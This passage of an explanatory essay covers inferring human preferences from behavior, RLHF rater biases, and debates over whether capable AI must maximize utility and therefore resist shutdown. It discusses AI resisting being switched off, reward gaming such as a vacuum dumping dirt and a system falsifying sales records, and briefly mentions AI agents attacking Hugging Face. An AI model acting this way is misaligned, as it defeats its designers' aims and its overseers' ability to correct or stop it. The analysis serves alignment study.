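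Let R be the reward function with the widest gap, D, between its best and worst policies. The machine's regret under R is how far its policy falls short of the best one. Under −R the worst policy becomes the best, so the machine's regret is how far its policy lies above R's worst one. The two regrets add up to D, so at least one of them is D/2 or more. Since behavior rules out neither R nor −R, the machine can't rule out a regret of at least D/2. This bound applies only to the worst case, and the machine's expected regret could be much lower if it has good grounds for treating −R as unlikely.

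### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because a short program can compute the policy by applying the pair's planner to its reward function. A few lines of code can also turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. Each degenerate pair is therefore almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair.

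In the umbrella case, a degenerate pair may even be the simplest, because the threshold program with zero reward needs one stored number, while the ordinary explanation needs three utilities and a formula.

This argument depends on the programming language, as Armstrong and Mindermann concede. One could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct planner and reward function, and every other pair takes pages of code. Switching languages changes every complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Their result therefore covers only "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negating a reward function or finding the largest of several numbers take little code.

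Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy does. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, because each degenerate pair has a trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a new pair that uses the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in others could still meet this requirement.

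Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible explanation of human behavior would be *more* complex than the degenerate ones, but this is less clear. They point out that a sensible explanation must contain a lot of detail about bias, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is irrational, and nobody has found a simple method for separating desires from errors. These arguments show that a sensible explanation is complicated, but human behavior is complicated too. If desires and biases produce the behavior, a program that simulates them might be the shortest way to generate it.

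Even so, choosing the simplest explanation would not reliably distinguish wanting something from hating it. If (p, R) is compatible with the policy, so is (−p, −R), and the two differ by only a couple of minus signs. For the walker, one pair maximizes 10, 8 and 0, and the other minimizes −10, −8 and 0. Which version is slightly shorter may depend on whether the language has a built-in command for finding the largest number or the smallest.

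### Assuming noisy rationality

The usual reply is to fix the planner in advance. Assuming that people always choose the best action is too strict, because a single slip would contradict it. Most researchers therefore assume noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, on which a person takes action a with probability

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b)).

The sum runs over all available actions b, Q(a) is the expected total reward if the person does a and then acts optimally, and β is a positive number that measures how reliably the person picks better actions. When the forecast is a 30 percent chance of rain, carrying the umbrella is worth 8 and leaving it is worth 7, so a walker with β = 1 carries it 73 percent of the time. When the forecast is 90 percent, carrying it is worth 7 more than leaving it, and the walker forgets it on fewer than 1 in 1,000 such days. Because people make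 worse mistakes less often, how often a person makes a mistake is evidence of how much they care about avoiding it.

Requiring β to be positive excludes the walker who minimizes, and the formula excludes the indifferent planner. The formula still allows rewards for the acts themselves, since some set of such rewards would reproduce any set of frequencies. To exclude those too, the observer must also assume that the walker cares about outcomes such as getting wet.

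Getting β wrong does little damage. Choices depend only on β multiplied by the rewards, so an observer who assumes half the true β infers rewards twice as large. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point for a closely related model. Other errors are worse. Recall the second walker, who values staying dry with the umbrella at only 6 and doubles every forecast. If this walker is noisily rational, the logarithm of the odds of carrying it is

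β(6 − 10(1 − 2p)) = 2β(8 − 10(1 − p)).

The right-hand side describes a walker with accurate beliefs, a utility of 8 and twice the β. The two sides are equal for every forecast up to 50 percent, so an observer who assumes accurate beliefs will infer 8, and more data from those days will make the observer more confident in that value. On higher forecasts, the second walker is already certain of rain, so their choices become no more reliable as the forecast rises, which could expose the error. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the wider problem that behavior does not fully determine either the agent's model of the world or its rewards.

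Small errors about how much an agent discounts the future can also be serious. Suppose entering a shop brings a reward of 90 and leaving it one step later brings a reward of −100. With a discount factor of 0.9, these cancel and don't affect behavior. An observer who uses 0.91 will value the visit at 90 − 91 = −1. Multiplying both rewards by 1,000 makes this error 1,000 times larger without changing the agent's behavior. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that a wide class of planners, those unaffected by canceling rewards of this kind, tolerate no error in the discount factor. It finds a similar problem with errors about how actions change the world.

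How worrying this is depends on the error. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarizes earlier work as showing that assuming the wrong planner almost always leads to the wrong reward function. But *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a theoretical study, found that inference is robust to many kinds of error if it assumes noisy rationality, and to none if it assumes perfect choice. The calculation gives no warning when it goes wrong. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes, it still produces a well-defined reward function, but that function may not be the agent's.

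Noisy rationality is also an odd account of limited minds. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a person would have to know the exact value of every action in order to make mistakes at the rates the formula requires.

### When human raters don't look closely

Developers of language models rely on noisy rationality when they train on human feedback. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit a reward function r to these judgments. The standard Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of choosing A over B as 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), which is noisy rationality with two options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) equates this model with the binary logit model that economists fit to consumers' choices. The survey adds that pooling many raters doesn't recover a neutral human preference, since the result depends on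 how the developers sample and combine the judgments.

When raters split between two answers, the answers may be about equally good, or one may have a serious flaw that few raters notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log odds of a choice as η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in reward on careful reflection, β is how much attention the rater pays to this pair, and η is a tendency to favor one option for some other reason, perhaps its format. Xing proves that choices alone can't separate the three, because for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of tendencies reproduces the data exactly. This is the same problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe, with β and η as the planner.

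Even when most raters pick the better answer in every pair, the fitted rewards can be in the wrong order. In Xing's example, the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. With one choice of preference rates, raters prefer A to B and A to C each 60 percent of the time, but they prefer B to C 88 percent of the time because C's faults are obvious beside B. The Bradley–Terry model then ranks B above A. It gives each answer a single score, so raising B's score to fit its large win over C also raises it relative to A. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a related example with four answers, in which the raters' choices lean toward one group of answers but the fitted rewards are higher on average for the other.

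Xing also tested whether any single set of scores could explain votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, even the best-fitting scores missed the pattern of wins by more than chance would explain (p = 0.008). The mismatch was small, and Xing cautions that mixing different voters and questions could have produced it without any lapse of attention.

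### Modeling particular mistakes

An observer can build known biases into the planner instead of treating all errors as noise. Researchers have done this for people who discount the future inconsistently, dislike risk or hold false beliefs. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites evidence that irrationality can even help an observer who models it correctly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a condition under which knowing what a rater believes removes the remaining ambiguity about how the rater values different courses of events.

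However, a model of one bias leaves out the others. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains some irrational behavior by imperfect memory, but acknowledges that its memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents. The paper also assumes that the person and the observer both know how the environment works.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried a more general method in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. They had a language model estimate how likely each choice was to reflect a cognitive bias, and used a lower β for choices that seemed biased so that these counted for less. They tested it on questions with a biased answer and a correct one, using simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Before this training, a language model answered 42.4 percent of the questions correctly. Training with a fixed β lowered this to 1.8 percent,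 while training with the adjusted β instead raised it to 67.6 percent.

The fixed β fails because, under noisy rationality, the option most people choose is assumed to be the better one. The adjusted β helps only when the judge can recognize the bias. For the 21 types of bias that the judge recognized more than 85 percent of the time, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points. For the four that it recognized less than 55 percent of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point. The method also requires someone to decide which choices are biased. Horter and colleagues assume that people's true preferences are the ones they would express without the bias, and acknowledge a risk of paternalism.

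### Looking at the mechanism

Evidence other than choices, such as response times, can help. Xing analyzed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice gave almost no information about how large the difference was, but average response times fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Slow replies could therefore help developers distinguish close calls from large differences that raters missed. The task tested eyesight rather than preferences, so it is still uncertain how well this would work for ratings of answers.

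Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which the internal process reveals what someone wants. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, though Bob's confidence suggests that his is even stronger. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that she will lose. The two reward functions are opposites, yet they lead to the same call. If Alice were a program, an engineer could check whether it estimates its chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behavior, and whether it calls when those chances are high or low.

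This works only if the engineer knows what the program's variables stand for. A variable called "chance of winning" might hold something else, and a brain has no labels. If a program stores −10, −8 and 0 and picks the smallest total, the engineer also has to decide whether it is minimizing what it values or using an unusual notation. MacAskill's foreign calculator raises a similar problem.

### Deciding what counts as a mistake

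Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as rational. The observer can't derive these from behavior. People plainly make such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being foolish. For the walker, it might be enough to assume that people dislike being soaked and that their complaints afterwards are usually sincere. Positive β, accurate beliefs and a list of biases are also normative assumptions, though researchers don't always present them that way. Learning the planner from examples requires them too, because someone has to supply examples in which the person's reward function is already known.

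The Allais choices show how inference from behavior can go wrong, because observers can interpret the same choices differently. An observer who assumes that rational people maximize expected utility will treat one of the two choices as an error and try to correct it, while one who accepts Buchak's rule will treat both as reasonable and respect them. Asking people may not settle which interpretation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

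Manipulation also makes it hard to infer what people want from their behavior. A person's full policy includes what they would buy after seeing a manipulative advertisement. An observer who assumes that people are always rational will conclude that the person wanted the product, and a machine that maximizes the inferred reward may then show more such advertisements. Another observer can assume that people choose well except when manipulated, and infer that the person's wants never changed. Both assumptions predict the same purchases, so more sales data can't show which is right.

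## Checking arguments that capable agents must maximize utility

Armstrong and Mindermann's results concern agents whose behavior we can already observe. According to a well-known argument, which alignment researchers call the coherence argument, future AI systems will maximize expected utility if they are capable enough. Steve Omohundro published an early version in 2007, and Yudkowsky developed it in essays such as *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, written for Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and alignment. In that essay, Yudkowsky asks why a machine would care that expected utility is popular with academics, and answers that agents who choose in other ways defeat their own purposes.

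The full argument has four steps:

1. An agent whose preferences violate the vNM axioms will accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off.
2. A sufficiently capable agent won't accept such a series.
3. A sufficiently capable agent therefore satisfies the axioms, and acts as if it maximizes expected utility.
4. An agent that maximizes expected utility pursues goals in the world, so it will probably gather resources and try to stop people from switching it off.

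### A money pump with prices

The usual evidence that violating the axioms is costly is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with the same goods it started with but less money. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) gives the example of an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. These preferences are circular, so no utility function over fruit fits them.

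Suppose the agent will pay up to 10 cents to swap a fruit for one it prefers, and a dealer charges 5 cents per swap. The agent starts with an apple and $1.

| Trade | Fruit afterwards | Money afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | apple | $1.00 |
| Apple for quince | quince | $0.95 |
| Quince for pear | pear | $0.90 |
| Pear for apple | apple | $0.85 |

The agent has the same apple and 15 cents less. If it keeps trading, after 20 trades it will have no money and a pear, which it likes less than the apple it started with.

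This pump works on an agent that considers each offer by itself. A sophisticated chooser that knew all three offers in advance would foresee that taking the pear leads back to the apple. It prefers the quince to the apple, so it would pay 5 cents once and keep the quince. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps for such agents, and Johan Gustafsson sets out many of them in a 2022 book.

Whether an agent has been exploited also depends on what it wants. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveler who pays an airline to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home. The traveler ends up back home with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited anyone, because the traveler wanted to spend time in Paris.

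### Shah's objection

The fruit trader might be like the traveler, valuing the whole sequence of apple, quince, pear and apple above any other and thinking 15 cents a fair price for it. In 2018, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah turned this possibility into a general objection. Every agent maximizes some utility function, as we saw with the greedy maximizer's reward function, even if it is only one that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. We therefore can't predict anything about how an agent will behave just from knowing that it maximizes utility.

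Shah's examples include a robot that just twitches and an agent that always picks the option labeled "A". Neither seems to pursue a goal, and probably no one could exploit the robot, because it doesn't trade.

This robot, whose motors run on random numbers, differs from one that plans to twitch as often as possible. The planner uses a utility function to choose its actions. It might stockpile spare parts and guard its power supply, because it can't twitch if it breaks down. The random robot does neither. If it breaks, we can still describe it as a perfect maximizer by choosing a utility function that gives 1 to breaking at exactly that moment, but the robot doesn't use that function to choose its actions.

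Shah adds that the vNM theorem would have very little content in a world without chance. If a machine could predict everything exactly, the axioms about gambles would be irrelevant, and the theorem would require little more than transitive preferences, meaning that a machine that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Such a machine could still be dangerous, but the danger would not follow from its preferences being transitive.

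He makes a similar point about the warning that a slightly wrong utility function leads to disaster. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to good histories of the world and 0 to bad ones, and its designer mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which someone stubs a toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the worst result of the error is a stubbed toe. The warning is more plausible for functions that get a general concept wrong, such as what makes a life go well.

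Shah thinks people may well build systems that pursue goals, but that the case for this has to rely on facts about people and how they build AI rather than on a theorem. He doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be harmless.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, agreed in a review that the vNM theorem doesn't imply goal-directed behavior. But she thought Shah had misread Yudkowsky, whom she took to claim only that *if* an agent pursues goals, expected utility is the right way to model it. She also argued that people will probably need powerful goal-directed systems to defend themselves against dangerous ones, so such systems are worth studying in any case. Shah replies to such critics that many readers came away believing the stronger claim. Kosoy's interpretation makes the argument easier to defend, but it removes the fourth step, because an argument that assumes an agent has goals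 can't show that capable agents will have them.

### Pressure toward coherence

Grace accepts that an agent could maximize expected utility and still do nothing that looks goal-directed. She argues that Shah's objection is about what is possible, when we want to know what is likely. Although a maximizer could behave in any way at all, some kinds of behavior may be more likely than others.

In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes, but could have had a membership at least as good for $5.

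Suppose that the program's internal workings favor better memberships and lower prices, but weigh the two inconsistently from one purchase to the next. The program then has a reason to change, even if an observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. It might correct itself, its developers might correct it, or users might switch to a more consistent competitor. Grace calls these incentives a force toward coherence.

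Grace expects this force to make agents better at pursuing what they already care about. Suppose an agent is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between 10 and 15 blue balls. If it becomes consistent, it is more likely to settle on a price of about 12 than to develop a desire to ride a dolphin or to buy balls in some particular order. She also expects it to waste less, and compares an incoherent agent to a company that cycles through three chief executives with different plans, each undoing the work of the last.

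She admits that nobody knows how strong the force is. People still make the Allais choices, even though humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent. According to AI Impacts, an agent will reform itself only if it can detect the problem, faces a large enough risk of loss to care, responds by wanting to become coherent, and can change its own preferences. An agent with cyclic preferences might instead decide that losing 15 cents is fine, since every trade was an improvement.

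In discussion with Grace, Shah agreed that coherence could turn an agent with weak goals into one with strong goals, though he too was unsure how strong the effect is. He mainly doubts the earlier inference that an intelligent agent must have any goals at all. Grace's examples don't support that inference, because each starts with an agent that already cares about something, such as money or colored balls.

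### Restricting what the utility function can be

Another reply to Shah is to exclude the utility functions his objection depends on. One proposal allows only functions of the state of the world at a given time. If the fruit trader's utility depends only on the fruit and money it ends up with, the three trades are a loss. Such a function also can't reward a twitch for its own sake.

The restriction excludes some reasonable preferences too. Someone may care whether an umbrella was a gift or stolen, though the umbrella is now the same in either case. We could add a record of the past to the description of each state, but then the utility function can again reward any history we like. Shah's main reply is that we would need a reason to expect an AI system to have preferences over states, and the theorem doesn't supply one.

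A second proposal is to count a system as goal-directed only if treating it as a maximizer is the most efficient way to predict what it does. Most people can predict a chess program better by asking which moves would help it win than by working through its code. For the twitching robot, predicting that it will twitch again is much easier than modeling the whole world and a utility function that favors each twitch.

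Shah objects that some of his relatives understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want things, which is no reason to fear that laptops will take over. We can avoid this objection by looking for the shortest program that predicts the behavior, since that doesn't depend on what the observer knows. But this test can miss real goals. The walker wants to stay dry, yet the threshold program is shorter than one that uses utilities. Using utilities would make the program shorter only if it also had to predict many other choices, such as those involving raincoats, taxis and bets on the weather.

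The strongest case for restricting the utility function comes from training. In a 2026 comment on Shah's essay, one critic points out that reinforcement learning usually grades an agent on later outcomes, so training would eliminate an agent that liked to trade in circles, much as evolution would. The critic cites that year's attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence, saying that agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to carry it out. Another commenter replies that Shah could accept all this. The coherence argument needs the premise that the agent cares about outcomes, and facts about training are one way to support that premise.

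### What it means to maximize on the inside

Grace's reply to Shah relies on preferences inside the agent, which can conflict even when its behavior looks consistent. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objects that nobody has explained what these preferences are. Grace suggests in a footnote that part of an agent may count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favor certain outcomes in a range of circumstances. Ngo points out that this defines preferences by behavior again, so Shah's objection still applies.

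Ngo compares utility to the health points in a video game. A character dies when its points reach zero, and one could prove theorems about when it's good to have more of them. Real people also die if they suffer too much damage. But a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about cells or metabolism. Another participant replied that a theorem about health points might still be very useful for deciding which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, and compared this to the way economists use utility. He is concerned about people who use utility functions to reason about how to design an AI system.

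The strength of this point depends on the system. An engineer can point to the numbers 10, 8 and 0 in the expected-utility program for umbrellas. If someone built the fruit trader from three written rules, one for each pair of fruits, the engineer could find the conflict by reading them. Nobody writes the rules of a neural network this way, so anyone who claims that a network maximizes utility internally needs to explain which parts represent outcomes and how those parts affect its choices.

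### Whether violating the axioms leads to a loss

Shah, Grace and Ngo mostly argue about what would follow if capable agents maximized expected utility. In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged the claim that capable agents must do so. Writers on AI safety often claim that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found that none of them proves this.

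| Theorem or argument | Conclusion | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| vNM, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility | Any mention of losses |
| Dutch books | People whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that lose for certain | Any limit on preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | Any mention of preferences or losses |
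| Complete class | A policy avoids being dominated only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities | An argument for complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

Shah replied that a short proof does connect money pumps to preferences. Suppose a function gives the amount an agent would pay to move from any situation to any other, and no loop of moves leaves the agent with less money. If the agent would pay to move from A to B and from B to C, it can't also be willing to move from C back to A for free, because the three moves would make a money pump. Thornley accepted the proof but said it shows only that the agent's preferences aren't circular, which is much weaker than maximizing expected utility. The proof also assumes that the agent has a price for every move.

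They still disagree about how misleading the phrase "coherence theorem" is. Shah thinks any summary of a theorem in ordinary English leaves out some assumptions. But they agree that money-pump arguments don't show that an agent must maximize expected utility unless we assume its preferences are complete.

### Avoiding exploitation with incomplete preferences

Thornley describes a way to tell whether an agent is indifferent between two options or has a gap in its preferences, meaning that it can't rank them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will strictly prefer either pot if we add a dollar to it. Now suppose a collector has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg may not change this, in which case the collector's preferences have a gap.

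Let A be the egg and a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The collector prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them. No utility function fits these preferences, because B would need the same utility as both A and A−, while A would need a higher utility than A−.

The gap appears to make the collector exploitable. A dealer offers the album in exchange for the egg and the dollar, and the collector may accept, since A is no better than B. The dealer then offers the egg for the album, and the collector may accept again, since B is no better than A−. The collector started with the egg and the dollar and now has only the egg.

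Unlike the fruit trader, the collector can stop this without acting against any preference, because the collector's ranking doesn't require either trade. Thornley suggests a general policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one you previously turned down. The collector gave up A to get B, so the policy rules out A−, and the collector keeps the album.

Following the policy could leave the agent worse off if it ever forced the agent to choose a worse option over a better one. Suppose an agent turned down A and must now choose between B, which the policy rules out because it is worse than A, and C, which is even worse than B. If strict preferences are transitive, C is also worse than A. An agent that knew the offers and could predict its own choices would therefore have kept A, because every later option was worse. Under those assumptions, the policy prevents every money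 pump for incomplete preferences and never makes the agent act against its preferences. This also weakens the case for the other vNM axioms, because Gustafsson assumes complete preferences in his money pumps for them.

The policy is compatible with Shah's point that every agent maximizes some utility function. Thornley says that an agent with incomplete preferences maximizes none, but Thornley and Shah are both right because they are talking about different functions. Although no function of the egg, the dollar and the album represents the collector's preferences, a function of the whole history of offers and choices can still assign 1 to whatever the collector does.

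Gaps like the collector's need not be irrational. *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (Mandler, 2025) explains that they can arise when people regard several conflicting utility functions as reasonable ways to decide. *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015) argues that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive, as long as they contain no loop that includes a strict preference. The collector's preferences meet this condition, but the fruit trader's do not.

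### Objections to the policy

In *Why Subagents?*, the researcher John Wentworth also held that incomplete preferences needn't lead to dominated strategies. He changed his mind, and he and David Lorell explain why in *Why Not Subagents?*. They imagine that they have to share a pizza and that either of them can veto a change of topping. Their utilities include these:

| Topping | David | John |
| --- | --- | --- |
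| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

We can treat the pair as one agent that prefers one topping to another only if both people do. It prefers pepperoni to mushroom, but has no preference between anchovy and either of the others.

Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom and the option to switch to anchovy, or with anchovy and the option to switch to pepperoni. John vetoes the first switch and David vetoes the second. On average David gets (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and John gets (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. If they sign a contract beforehand to give up both vetoes, David gets (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 and John gets (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Both are better off, and the pair now acts as if it ranked pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

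The contract can fail if one kind of offer is more common. Suppose John and David start with anchovy three times out of four. David would then average 2.25 with the contract and 2.5 without it. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomize. If David gives up his veto with probability one third, anchovy is as common as before, and the only change is that pepperoni replaces mushroom. David's average rises to 2.75, and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps of this kind have a reason to fill them. They acknowledge some problems, such as that the two people might disagree about which offers are likely.

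In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replies that this tests only one rule for choosing with incomplete preferences, a shortsighted one that rejects any trade either person dislikes. If the two people knew they could trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, they could make both trades without a contract.

This is a good answer when the offers come one after another, but in the calculation above the pair gets only one offer. Thornley's policy doesn't help there, because neither veto leaves the pair with a topping worse than the one it turned down. The pair does worse on average than it could, though this isn't a money pump, because the pair isn't certain to lose. To do better, it has to choose a plan for both situations before it knows which one it will face.

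In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen proposes a rule for sequences of choices. He wants an agent's preferences never to force it into a sure loss. He also wants the agent never to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when its preferences allow it to. Petersen derives conditions under which an agent with incomplete preferences can meet both requirements.

A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* worries that this rule fills the gaps in the agent's preferences from the start. As the commenter understands the rule, the agent picks a plan when someone turns it on, and from then on acts as though its preferences were complete. This matters because Thornley hoped to use gaps to make AI systems safer. A system with no preference about whether anyone presses its shutdown button wouldn't spend resources on causing or preventing the press. But a system that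 commits at the start to a plan in which nobody presses the button might act as if it wanted to keep running. The commenter offers this tentatively, but it shows that avoiding exploitation doesn't guarantee staying neutral about shutdown.

### Whether capable agents avoid every loss

The philosopher Adam Bales examined the remaining steps in 2023. He agrees with Shah that acting as if one maximizes expected utility is compatible with any behavior. He also finds a gap in the first step, unrelated to completeness, because no one has produced a money pump for Continuity. An agent that refuses to risk a terrible outcome at any odds might pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent chance of it, and also a penny to avoid a 0.01 percent chance. This may be unwise, but each penny buys some safety, so the agent isn't certain to end up worse off.

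Bales also doubts that capable agents will avoid every possible money pump. Company boards face strong pressure to decide well, and many of them vote by majority. Suppose a board has three members with these rankings:

- Alice: Z ≻ X ≻ Y
- Bob: X ≻ Y ≻ Z
- Carol: Y ≻ Z ≻ X

On a company's board, one majority can prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X. The board then has the same kind of cycle as the fruit trader, yet companies with such boards survive. Perhaps nobody is in a position to exploit them, or majority voting has advantages that outweigh the risk.

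An agent loses nothing to a money pump unless someone operates it, which requires knowing the agent's preferences and being able to supply the goods. Someone who wants to take advantage of an AI system may find it easier to lie to it, and consistent preferences don't protect against that. Making a system perfectly coherent also takes effort that its developers could use to improve it in other ways. If the system has to consider the world in enough detail, acting exactly like a maximizer may require more computation than any machine can do.

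An AI system might not want its successor to be coherent. Suppose a system that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A is designing its successor. A coherent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If it prefers A to C, it may pay to exchange C for A, which the original system would regard as paying to make things worse.

Bales concludes that developers and competition will probably push advanced systems toward avoiding exploitation, mainly in the situations they are most likely to face. A system might approximate a maximizer when it trades with people, even if it would choose quite differently in situations that never come up. This conclusion is much weaker than the original second step but more plausible, and it is close to Grace's view. We still couldn't predict anything from it without knowing what kind of utility function the system approximately maximizes.

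### Questions to ask about a particular argument

Suppose an AI system buys stock for a chain of fruit shops. Someone argues that the system is too capable for suppliers to money-pump, so it maximizes utility and will resist anyone who tries to switch it off.

What the claim that the system maximizes utility predicts depends on what the utility function ranges over. If it ranges over whole histories, the claim fits any behavior, including letting someone switch the system off. If it ranges over the shops' fruit and cash at the end of each day, the system shouldn't pay to trade apples for quinces and then back again, but it also has no reason to care whether it runs tomorrow. The prediction that it will resist shutdown requires a function that includes later profits, and the system's skill at avoiding money pumps doesn't show that it has one.

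The next question is whether the system uses this function or an observer has only ascribed it to the system. A fixed list of maximum prices could prevent circular trades without any calculation of utility. Engineers might be able to check by editing the part that represents future profits, as with the expected-utility program for umbrellas. They would also want to know whether the system predicts how being switched off would affect profits, because a system that never considers this can't resist shutdown for the sake of profits.

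Finally, the person making the claim should say in advance what would count against it. If the system pays to trade apples for quinces and back again, and they explain that it must enjoy trading, no purchase could prove them wrong. A small discount is a better test of whether the system's preferences are complete. If it sometimes picks one supplier's crate and sometimes another's, it may be indifferent or its preferences may have a gap. Taking a cent off one price should settle the choice if the system is indifferent, but may make no difference if there is a gap. The claim about shutdown requires a separate test, such as whether the system will give up some of today's profit to keep itself running tomorrow.

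## Telling a training reward from the goals of the trained system

Someone might try to find out what the fruit-shop system wants by asking how its developers trained it. If they rewarded it for profit, it may seem obvious that the system wants profit and will resist shutdown to protect it. This doesn't follow, because writers on alignment have used "utility function" and "objective" for four different things:

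- The designers' aim is what they hope the system will bring about, such as shops that sell fresh fruit and stay in business.
- The training reward is the number that the training process tries to increase, such as each day's recorded profit. Developers often use a loss instead, which training tries to decrease.
- A learned objective is something inside the trained system that represents outcomes and that the system uses to choose between actions. There may not be one.
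- A fitted utility function is one that an observer infers from the system's behavior.

A system that falsified its sales records, for example, could earn a high reward and defeat the designers' aim.

### What a reward function can express

Sometimes designers mistakenly choose a training reward that doesn't match their aim, as with the vacuum cleaner that earned points by dumping dirt and cleaning it up again. In other cases, no reward function expresses their aim. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that we can think of any goal as maximizing the expected total of a reward signal, which is now called the reward hypothesis. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that whether this is true depends on what one means by a goal.

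If the goal is a fixed policy that picks one action in each state, a reward function can always express it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs one that gives +1 for the chosen action and −1 for any other. This is almost the same as the greedy maximizer's reward function, which fits any behavior.

Preferences over whole histories are harder to express. The same paper shows that, in the setting it studies, adding up rewards is enough only if the preferences satisfy an additivity axiom as well as the vNM axioms. Suppose the walker goes on a two-day trip, and each dry day is worth 10 and each wet day 0. If the days simply add up, staying dry on the second day is worth 10 whatever happened on the first. But a walker who got soaked on the first day might care only half as much about the second. The trip is then worth

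r₁ + m₁r₂,

where the multiplier m₁ is 1 after a dry day and 0.5 after a wet one. A reward function can't express this without the multiplier, unless the description of the second day includes what happened on the first.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the reward hypothesis doesn't allow for options that an agent can't compare, so the collector with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album has no reward function either. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, but neither affirms nor rejects it.

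### How reward changes a policy

Even a reward function that captures the designers' aim exactly may not produce a system that pursues it. To see why, consider again the engineer who gives a robot 10, 8 or 0 points after each walk. Suppose the robot has one adjustable number θ for each forecast, and carries the umbrella with probability P = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). It starts with θ = 0, so P = 0.5. After each walk, a basic policy-gradient method called REINFORCE makes this update:

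change in θ = α × R × (d/dθ) log π(a).

Here R is the reward, α sets the size of the step, and π(a) is the probability that the robot gave to the action it took. The derivative says which way to move θ to make that action more likely. It equals 1 − P if the robot carried the umbrella and −P if it didn't. With α = 0.1, one walk has these effects:

| What happened | Reward | Change in θ | New chance of carrying |
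| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carried the umbrella | 8 | +0.4 | 60% |
| Left it, stayed dry | 10 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Left it, got wet | 0 | 0 | 50% |

If the chance of rain is p, the average change is αP(1 − P)(8 − 10(1 − p)). This is positive exactly when p is above 0.2, so enough training with small steps will bring the robot close to the walker's policy.

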